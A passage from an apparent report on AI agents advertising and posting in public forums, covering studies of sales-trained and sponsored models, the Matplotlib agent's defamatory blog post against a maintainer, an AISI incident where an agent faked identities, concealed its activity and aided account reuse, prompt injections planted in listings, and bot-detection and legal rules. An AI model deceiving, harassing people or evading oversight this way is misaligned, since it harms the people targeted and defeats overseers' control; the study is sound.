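An operator's orders and interests are fairly easy to document when somebody knows what the operator owns, as with eudaemon_0's messaging app. The iLands emails are less clear evidence that agents advertise because they need to earn, since agents with nothing to earn have also written to strangers.

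Advertising that spreads through repetition is harder to trace. Agents could pick up a product's name from one another, as they did with invented names on the German wiki, and those repeating it would be advertising the product for free, possibly without their operators knowing.

If operators keep the agents whose posts get attention and switch off the rest, the agents that remain will be the better advertisers, even if none of them learned anything. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of rewards through training rather than this kind of selection. With training, they can compare the same model before and after.

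### Training a model on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products and was told to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the pitches and chose the product they would buy. El and Zou kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

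They repeated this with campaign statements for simulated voters and with posts about news articles for simulated social media users. Then they had each trained model compete against its original version on new material and used GPT-4o to check the results for misleading content.

The best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is in percentage points, since the trained Llama model won 56.3% of its contests instead of the 50% expected from a tie. The deception figure is a relative increase in the share of its pitches flagged as misleading, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. The two figures also come from different versions of the training.

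El and Zou ran the check for misleading content three times, and the 14.0% rise comes from only one of those runs. The percentages they report imply that in that run GPT-4o flagged 18 of the original model's 1,024 pitches and 28 of the trained model's, while in each of the other two it flagged 26 for both models.

The researchers also repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience. The first set of customers had short biographies, some of them borrowed from film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The second had only an age, sex, education level, income and type of home area. These are the sales results for text feedback:

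| Simulated customers | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Biographies | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Only Llama with the demographic profiles clearly fits the idea of a trade-off between sales and honesty, since it both sold more and misled more. Qwen became much better at selling to the same customers with almost no change in honesty. With the biographies, Qwen misled slightly more often but sold hardly any more.

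The largest rise in deception was on social media. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of their contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one post, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Llama's posts also became more popular after the same training, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The headline election result combines Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes with the training that produced that rise.

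The definition of disinformation was also crude. GPT-4o flagged any number that didn't appear in the source, so it would catch an invented death toll but miss a false claim without a number. For sales, GPT-4o looked for pitches that recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive practices, which isn't quite the same as checking whether a pitch was true. Its labels did match human judgements for 18 of the 20 sales pitches checked.

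A simulated customer is also unusually easy to fool. In one example, the trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. A real buyer might check the listing, read reviews or return the case, but the simulated customer saw only the two pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up details and so push a model towards honesty.

People preferred one trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The result is less certain than reported because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 products. The test supports the finding that training made the descriptions more appealing, but it didn't examine whether misleading claims were the cause.

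Later studies don't settle whether sales pressure makes models lie. In a related experiment, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of training on live interactions. Training that rewarded honesty made the model lie less often. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining agents, reports strategic deception and warns that it could appear in real agents trained to maximise financial gain.

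However, lying may not be a very good way to sell. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents competing in bids deceived at a rate above 84% even when nobody had mentioned deception. When explicitly allowed to deceive, GPT-5 put more deception into its bids, but this didn't help it win. The seller in *Learning to Sell* (2026) improved by working out how much each buyer would pay and matching buyers to products, neither of which requires a false claim. Part of the gain came from not agreeing to low-margin deals too early, as untrained models tended to do.

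### A sponsor in the prompt

A company can make a model promote something by adding a line to its prompt, without training it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models this way, and Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. In the main test, the model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500–700.

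The open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. The rate for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

In another test, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The open models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. About three in ten of these customers would therefore have received a sales pitch without being clearly told it was sponsored. The rates for the OpenAI models were similar, at 45% and 69%.

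Disclosure rates are easy to get wrong. An early version of the rerun found a concealment rate of only 3%, because the model that judged the answers was also given the assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors but which the customer would never have seen.

The models complied most often when the prompt told them to promote payday lenders to a user who had described money troubles, which was also the case where complying could do the most harm. The open models promoted the lenders in 95.8% of trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These figures come from a simple keyword search, so they include some answers that named a lender to warn against it, but a manual check suggested that such answers were rare.

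People often follow sponsored advice. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways. Afterwards, they asked participants which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those answers that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

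| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

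The labels may have helped a little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a true drop of ten points. Most people who saw the warning and the labels still chose a sponsored book.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books, gave the alternatives short, flat descriptions and attached warnings to them. They rarely needed to make anything up, and fabrication was only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Conversations in which the chatbots did more to undersell the alternatives were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't vary underselling separately, so it may not be the cause.

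It is less clear that the readers were worse off. Between 30% and 39% kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade. However, the participants weren't paying for the book, and a mediocre novel is a small loss compared with the several hundred dollars a traveller loses by paying twice as much for a similar flight.

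### Persuading people to give money

The best evidence that AI can persuade people to give away money comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Each participant received a £1 bonus and had a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could then donate any part of the bonus to the charity.

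Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, people who talked to Claude gave about 21p more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate, but most of its advantage came from larger donations. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1 and found no detectable effect from either conversation.

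Persuading people to give money is much harder for an agent sending cold emails than it was in this study. The participants had agreed to take part, were being paid for their time and typically chatted for ten minutes. The money was a bonus they had just received, and the charity was familiar. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People who get an unexpected email from an iLands agent can delete it after one line, and the agent is asking for their own money.

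Reaching people matters as much as persuading them. If one recipient in 50 had a conversation like those in the experiment and gave as generously, the average email would raise less than half a penny. An agent might ask for more than £1, but people would presumably be more careful with a larger sum.

An email also removes much of what made the AI persuasive. In experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. But its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying. These limits reduced the average number of checkable claims per conversation from 37 to 12.

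Across the groups compared, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were nearly as likely to feel that their partner was honest when more of the claims were false. An agent trying to persuade people therefore gains little from accuracy unless someone else checks its claims.

### Persuading agents to buy

A shopping agent has its own weaknesses, though it should be harder to flatter than a person. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market where some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants and building contractors. A shopping agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one.

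The researchers measured how much each purchase benefited the customer:

*benefit = value of the order if it meets every requirement − price paid*

They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $10, a customer who gets it for $9 with the outdoor seating they asked for gains $11. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $9.

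When the agents received only the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

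The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. They suspect this helps explain the harm from long lists, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first. A seller could exploit this preference for first offers without lying, by appearing in every search and replying at once.

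Other sellers in the simulation did lie, because the researchers gave some restaurants fake awards, fake reviews or false warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Some listings contained prompt injections, including a fake system message with instructions to choose that restaurant regardless of what else the agent found.

These results come from 2025 models in a market with invented customers, and newer agents may compare offers more carefully. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, when the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the open models chose the sponsored flight only 1% of the time and the OpenAI models never did. As a simple precaution, an operator could put the same request in a shopping agent's configuration file, though it might work less well when sellers can plant text in the listings.

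### Four harms, and one true post

Promotion by agents can do harm through a false claim, a hidden interest, a false appearance of agreement or sheer volume. Checking facts prevents only the first. Suppose Heron posts this on a forum:

"My memory file got corrupted last night. SafeCopy restored it in four seconds. It costs $5 a month."

If SafeCopy didn't restore the file, the post is false and could cost its readers money. But suppose every word is true.

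If Heron's operator makes SafeCopy, the post still hides a commercial interest. Readers who knew this would take the story less seriously, since the operator is unlikely to let its agent post about the times SafeCopy failed. The sponsored chatbots did something similar when they gave dull but accurate descriptions of rival books.

Suppose the operator runs 200 agents, deliberately corrupts each one's memory file and has SafeCopy restore it. All 200 agents can truthfully post that SafeCopy restored their memory. Readers would see what looked like 200 satisfied customers, although one seller had tested its own product 200 times. Adding "I have a commercial interest in SafeCopy" to each post wouldn't fully correct this, because readers might still think that 200 separate businesses had chosen to sell it. They would also need to know that the accounts share an operator.

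Finally, suppose Heron is the only account and openly names its operator, but leaves the same comment under 2,000 discussions. If 100 people see each comment and spend three seconds on it, readers lose about 167 hours in total. Operators of other agents pay for the computation used to fetch the comments, and other backup tools become harder to find. This happened on Moltbook in January, when invitations to trade upvotes flooded the site.

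Detecting each of these harms takes different evidence. A buyer can test whether SafeCopy works, but only payment or ownership records will reveal a hidden interest. A forum may be able to tell that 200 accounts share a server. Anyone who can see the whole forum can easily measure the volume of comments, but a reader who sees Heron's comment once has no reason to complain.

### The case for disclosed recommendations

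An agent could be a useful reviewer because it can run a backup tool 40 times, record every failure and publish the log, which few human customers would bother to do. A better version of Heron's post might read: "My operator makes SafeCopy. It restored 38 of 40 files in my tests and failed on the two largest. A free tool restored all 40 but took longer." This is still an advertisement, but readers can judge the evidence and may choose the free tool.

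Recommendations can also help people find things they wouldn't have found alone. Salvi and colleagues point out that a shopping assistant could help people work out what they want and warn them about misleading claims. In the simulated market, agents could ask a restaurant about details that its listing didn't mention. Banning agents from recommending products would remove these benefits as well as the spam.

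*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labeling AI answers that rely on commercially connected sources, with a short note that the connection doesn't imply that the answer is wrong. It also warns that too many labels could harm legitimate content.

Labeling only the product may not be enough, though. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that a sponsor can influence which products an assistant mentions and how it describes the competition, all in the assistant's usual voice. There may then be no separate advertisement to label. This could be why the "Sponsored" labels had so little effect in the book experiment. They identified the promoted books, but the chatbot still described the other books unfairly.

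Disclosure is therefore more useful alongside a fair comparison that gives the same facts about each option. A table of two flights to Mumbai, for example, makes the price difference obvious. Such a comparison helps less when every option is bad. A user in financial trouble may still take out a payday loan after seeing an honest table of payday lenders with each sponsor clearly marked.

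## Admission, labelling and removal of agents in public forums

Anyone who runs a forum has to decide whether agents may join, how readers will recognise them, and what to do about accounts that break the rules. The investor Dorothy Chang set the rules for a chatroom where 14 agents talked while their owners had dinner in New York. According to The Indian Express, she limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links, and let the agents share only information their owners had cleared.

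The time limit capped how much the agents could post, since Chang worried that they might crash the site. The ban on links made it harder for one agent to direct another to a harmful skill file. The rule about information was probably the weakest, because it relied on each agent to keep to what its owner had permitted. But Chang knew who owned the agents, so she could contact the owner if one misbehaved. A public forum full of strangers needs another way to reach the person responsible for an agent.

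Mistakes do more harm on Reddit, which guards against bots, than on Moltbook, which guards against people. A person whom Reddit mistakes for a bot may lose a community they have belonged to for years, while a person who fails Moltbook's puzzle can still read the site and send an agent instead.

### The Matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, which volunteers maintain on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. On 10 February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) on its own blog, about a pull request it had opened to make some of the code run faster. The post describes a script that replaced one function in all 52 places where it appeared. The project's automatic tests failed almost immediately.

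Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and Matplotlib required a person to be involved in any new code contribution. The task was also labelled "good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer writing up the problem than fixing it would have taken, because the aim was to teach somebody.

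The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post that attacked him by name and included invented facts. In the reply, which Willison (2026) reprints, it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later published an apology but left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects.

Shambaugh had the impression that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The agent's argument has some appeal, since a maintainer can test code without knowing who wrote it, but the task was meant for teaching, and good code alone wouldn't have served that purpose. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from a person either.

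The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, though one line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator's only advice was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

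How much the agent did on its own is still disputed. Shambaugh puts the chance that it wrote and published the post without instructions or approval at 75%. He gives 20% to the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% to a person having written it while pretending to be an agent. With help from a reader, he found activity around the clock for 59 hours in GitHub's records, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running, but the operator could have sent it a one-line instruction at any time in the first eight hours. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but also that an operator could easily prompt one to do it.

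The agent's SOUL.md included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", though it also told the agent not to be an asshole. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file, which the agent could edit. So the operator may have written a combative persona and neglected it, or the agent may have made itself more combative over time, and Shambaugh suspects a bit of both.

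Matplotlib handled the first two decisions well because it had a rule on admission and Shambaugh recognised the agent from the agent's website. But closing the pull request didn't stop the agent, and nobody could reach its operator.

### Invented identities

MJ Rathbun admitted to being an agent, but an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used false identities. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agent was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, then created several fake people to press a real maintainer to approve the code. A maintainer caught the code and refused it.

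When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. An agent in the test also left messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did so. Banning one account would therefore have achieved little. A forum also could not safely treat support from several accounts as support from several people. Having a person read the code carefully was effective.

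AISI ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible without going beyond its scope. AISI found no resulting harm. It can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was acting inside a fictional test.

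### Consent and the Zurich experiment

People can object to an undisclosed bot even if it does nothing as harmful as this. Researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The members didn't know that some of the accounts arguing with them were bots. The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and made it public in April 2025.

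The prompt that Willison reprints forbade lying about facts and real events, but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". A reader can't separate the two, because someone who changes their mind after a stranger describes a painful experience has relied on that experience having happened. Willison called the idea that an invented anecdote might have influenced him "abhorrent".

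A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024, but neither the committee nor the researchers could consent on behalf of the forum's members. The researchers had a reason for secrecy, since people may argue differently once they know they are talking to a machine. But they could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to talk to partners that might be AI. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their fundraising experiment much this way.

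The secrecy didn't even guarantee a fair comparison. Willison points out that debaters, human or machine, who are allowed to invent a life story could beat those who stick to the truth. If the bots' accounts had been labelled, members would have known that any childhood or career the bots described was made up.

### Written rules

Reddit now requires automated accounts to be labelled. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the change on 25 March 2026 under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "App" label, which began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit continues to remove accounts that break its rules, and MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet* puts removals of bot accounts at about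 100,000 a day.

Some sites settled their rules for scripted bots long before agents arrived. On the English-language Wikipedia, an operator generally has to explain what a bot will do and get approval from experienced volunteers before running it from a separate account. This process suits a script that fixes broken links, but an agent that picks its own tasks is harder to approve. X has a label for automated accounts that names the account behind them. Mastodon lets owners mark an account as automated, though each server makes its own rules. TecnoAndroid points out that the volunteers who run those servers have no large moderation team to enforce the rules. iLands agents have emailed some of these volunteers.

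Software projects are often stricter, because somebody has to review every contribution. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* and NumPy's *AI Policy* bar autonomous agents, as does the *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, which teaches researchers to program. However, Meltano, which makes software for moving data, accepts code that an agent wrote.

| Project | What agents may do | What people who use AI must do |
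|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | They may not open issues or pull requests, or comment | Understand and check the result, and describe their use of AI in the pull request |
| NumPy | They may not submit code on their own | Name the tools, explain how they used them and identify the AI-generated parts |
| The Carpentries | They may not contribute, though the organisation's own simpler automation may | Explain or change a contribution if a maintainer thinks it breaks the policy |
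| Meltano | They may write code | Review the final changes themselves and tick a disclosure box |

Matplotlib may also ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub. Shambaugh wrote on the disputed pull request that Matplotlib's policy would adapt as AI became more capable and reliable.

In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a discussion among developers of scientific software, one participant prefers to close poor contributions as "low effort" without asking whether AI wrote them. Maintainers then don't have to guess, but they still have to read each contribution to judge its quality, which is the time-consuming part. A ban on agents saves that time only if agents disclose that they are agents.

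The same discussion quotes the rules of mypy, a tool that checks Python code. Its developers are neutral about AI in general but discourage new contributors from using AI, because they want people who will come to understand the code and stay. Matplotlib's beginner tasks serve a similar purpose, which an agent can't fulfil however well it programs.

### Tools for telling agents from people

Self-declared labels take little effort and work well for operators who want to follow the rules. They fail when an agent or its operator gains by not disclosing. If a forum bans agents and finds them only by their labels, it punishes the honest ones. Shambaugh might have spent time reviewing MJ Rathbun's code if its website hadn't identified it as an agent. A label also doesn't show whether the agent chose its words or a person dictated them.

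A reverse CAPTCHA can't show this either. Platformer describes a widely shared fake post about agents testing each other by clicking a button 10,000 times in less than a second. A real test of that kind would have the same flaw as Moltbook's arithmetic puzzles.

Operator verification links an account to an email address, a phone number or, on Moltbook, an account on X. It gives the forum someone to contact and makes additional accounts harder to create. But operators can buy accounts in bulk, as the Israeli firm IntelEye did, and the recorded owner may have stopped monitoring the agent.

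An agent identifier would go further by staying with the agent from site to site. In one possible design, the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key published by the agent's operator. A registry could vouch for the key and privately record who the operator is, so that a forum could send complaints without learning the operator's name. However, the signature shows only which key signed the request. Somebody could steal the key, as became possible when Moltbook's access keys leaked. An operator could also discard a key with a bad reputation and make another, unless new keys cost money or come with few privileges.

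Before issuing a proof-of-personhood credential, an issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one. World ID, for example, does this by scanning irises. The person's phone can then prove to a site that it holds a valid credential and supply a code that works only there. The site can refuse a second account with the same code, but two sites can't compare codes to track the person.

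Reddit asks for this sort of proof only when an account looks suspicious. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists World ID, Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device, among the accepted methods. A passkey is weaker evidence because it shows only that somebody unlocked a device, and one person may own several devices. A larger weakness of all these methods is that a person can pass the check and then hand the account to an agent.

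A platform can apply rate limits without telling agents from people. A limit of 20 comments a day hardly affects most human users, but it stops one account from posting thousands. Because an operator can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts, it works best alongside measures that make accounts hard to get.

Behavioural detection relies on patterns such as very fast posting, which can trigger a check on Reddit, according to Biometric Update. It can catch agents that never declare themselves, but it also catches accounts run by people. On the weekend of 17 October 2026, Instagram took the official page of the No Kings protest movement offline for about 90 minutes while activists mobilised across the United States. Garbage Day's *The AI Companies All Know That Software Is About To Die* reports that Meta called this a mistake and said it had detected a Claude tool reading profiles,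 posts and hashtags through the account, in bursts at about four times the earlier rate.

No Kings replied that it had posted only a few times that Saturday. Both statements could be true, because Meta was describing reading rather than posting. If a volunteer used an AI tool to browse Instagram, Meta's system treated a political movement's account as a bot because of one person's browsing. Nobody outside Meta can check the records, so it isn't certain that anyone used such a tool.

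### Why most flagged accounts may be people

A detector can be right about most accounts and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the people. It therefore flags 900 agents and 4,950 people. The share of flagged accounts that really are agents is

*agents flagged ÷ (agents flagged + people flagged) = 900 ÷ 5,850 ≈ 15%*

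If the forum banned every flagged account, it would ban more than five people for each agent. The result depends on how common agents are and how often the detector is wrong about people:

| Agents among accounts | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flagged accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

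A second check helps a great deal. Suppose the forum in the first row asks flagged accounts to prove that a person is behind them. If 98% of the people pass, 99 people fail. If a fifth of the agents pass because their operators complete the check for them, 720 agents fail. Agents then make up 88% of the accounts that fail. This is a good reason to ask for proof, as Reddit does, rather than ban accounts on suspicion.

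Repeating the scan produces more false flags. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about 40% of people at least once in ten weeks. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, including fast typists and people who use software to operate a website because of a disability. They may also find the second check hardest.

### Anonymity and legitimate help

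A ban on agents can also exclude people who choose every word they post. Someone who can't use a keyboard might dictate a comment to an agent for it to submit. Matplotlib allows AI for translation and proofreading, but its ban on agents that interact directly with the project makes no exception for dictation. NumPy also permits translation and grammar correction, but otherwise tells contributors not to let AI speak for them.

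A fairer rule would depend on whether a person chose the content of a post and accepts responsibility for it. This would be harder to enforce, since a careless operator can claim to have read everything. Maintainers could at least ask the person to explain the work, which NumPy expects its contributors to be able to do.

Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to be identified as agents and traceable to their operators, and that oblige platforms to enforce both requirements. Without such rules, an agent can damage someone's reputation while its operator risks nothing. But a forum that published every operator's name would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as activists or people avoiding a stalker. Shambaugh himself found clues to the operator's location and withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

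He invited the operator to come forward by writing to him anonymously with a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove that the writer controlled the agent. A forum could likewise hold operators accountable without publicly naming them. It could require each agent's operator to provide a working contact address and prove control of the agent, while the platform keeps the operator's legal name for serious cases.

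A contact address wouldn't have been enough here, because the operator knew about the complaints and left the agent running. The forum therefore also needs to be able to suspend an account whether or not the operator answers. Unlike deletion, suspension leaves the evidence in place. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that the public could still see what it had done.

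## Legal duties and liability

An AI agent isn't a legal person in the EU or the United States, so nobody can fine or sue it. Any penalty for its posts has to fall on a person or company behind it, and there may be six such people or companies.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's default behaviour, and who may use it through the developer's own service | Requests that reach its service, but nothing about a downloaded model running elsewhere |
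| Maker of the agent software | The default persona, the tools, and when the agent asks for permission | Often nothing after the download |
| Hosting platform | The servers, the agent's balance and its access to email | Any messages and logs it keeps |
| Operator | The instructions, the accounts and the off switch | The agent's purpose, the operator's own business interests, and any logs the operator bothers to read |
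| Advertiser | The offer, the commission and the terms for promoting it | Payments and sales, though perhaps not the posts behind them |
| Forum | Admission, labels and removal | Posts and server addresses across many accounts, but no private instructions |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both trained and ran the agents that wrote on the German wiki, so there was little doubt about where to send a complaint. But when an OpenClaw agent runs on a downloaded model, all six parties may be strangers to one another.

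Most laws that could apply to an agent's message were written with people or simpler bots in mind. The US federal amounts below are the maximums set in January 2025.

| Law | Who has the duty | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of an AI system | The system is meant to interact directly with people | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
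| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses and anyone acting for them | They mislead consumers, for example by hiding an advertisement | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected for large cross-border cases |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except small ones | Users can post advertising | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot | They deceive people about the bot to get a sale or a vote | None stated |
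| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Endorsement Guides | Advertisers, endorsers and go-betweens | An endorser has a hidden connection to the seller | None directly |
| FTC review rule | Businesses | They create or buy fake reviews or testimonials | $53,088 per violation |
| US CAN-SPAM Act | Whoever sends a commercial email or gets someone else to send it | The email mainly promotes a product or service | $53,088 per email |

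### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people are told when they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market, or into use, under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, people must be told by the first interaction, unless the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

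The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the transparency duty to agents, including bots on social networks, even when the agent writes first. An AI label at the top of an agent's email could meet the duty, but a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough.

Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose the person it is acting for. When an agent is selling something, this may matter more to the reader than the AI label. But Article 50 itself mentions only the AI, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. It is unclear whether an agent breaks the law if it discloses that it is an AI but hides its client.

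The provider can also be hard to identify. PawLogic is the obvious candidate for iLands. OpenClaw is less clear. Open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but suppliers of components need not, and OpenClaw's makers could argue that software without a model is only a component. If they are right, the provider may be whoever adds the model and starts the agent, possibly a hobbyist. The Act's exemption for purely personal use might not protect that person, because it covers people who use an AI system, not those who provide one. The guidelines also treat any activity that regularly earns money as professional.

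People who use an AI system professionally have a separate duty to label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines exclude ordinary advertising text from this duty, except for claims about subjects such as health. Article 50 therefore places few further requirements on product promotion once readers know they are dealing with an AI.

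The disclosure duty also does not cover someone who copies a chatbot's messages onto Reddit, because readers there are dealing with a person. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt too. A secret experiment like the one in Zurich might qualify for this exemption, though it used models that companies sell for other purposes.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gives systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply, but it didn't postpone the duty to inform people. That duty took effect after the agents on the German wiki had stopped posting in early July.

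The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in the table for a large company and the lower for a small one, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

### Hidden advertising and fake reviews

An AI label doesn't reveal who profits from a post, but consumer law covers that disclosure. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans hiding a business purpose and posing as a consumer, according to the list reproduced in *Misleading commercial practices*. The directive's current text, consolidated in September (European Union, 2026), extends a business's duties to anyone acting on its behalf. That includes paid influencers, and Net Influencer notes that free products can count as payment. It is doubtful that "anyone" could include software, but a court could treat an agent's post as its operator's own.

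Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give users a way to declare commercial posts. A platform that merely hosts an unlawful post is generally not liable unless it knows about the post and fails to act. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites more broadly from claims over content that others provide. It is unsettled whether Section 230 would protect a company like PawLogic, whose own system helps write the messages.

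The FTC's Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of any connection that would affect how people judge an endorsement, such as ownership or a commission. Since 2023 they have also covered endorsers that only appear to be individuals, which fits an agent with a human persona. The Guides aren't binding rules, so the FTC has to prove deception in each case.

The FTC's review rule has been binding since October 2024. Businesses may not create or buy testimonials from customers who don't exist or never used the product. The rule also bans buying or selling followers and views that come from bots, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake. To collect a civil penalty, the FTC must show that the business knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew.

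### Bots and unsolicited email

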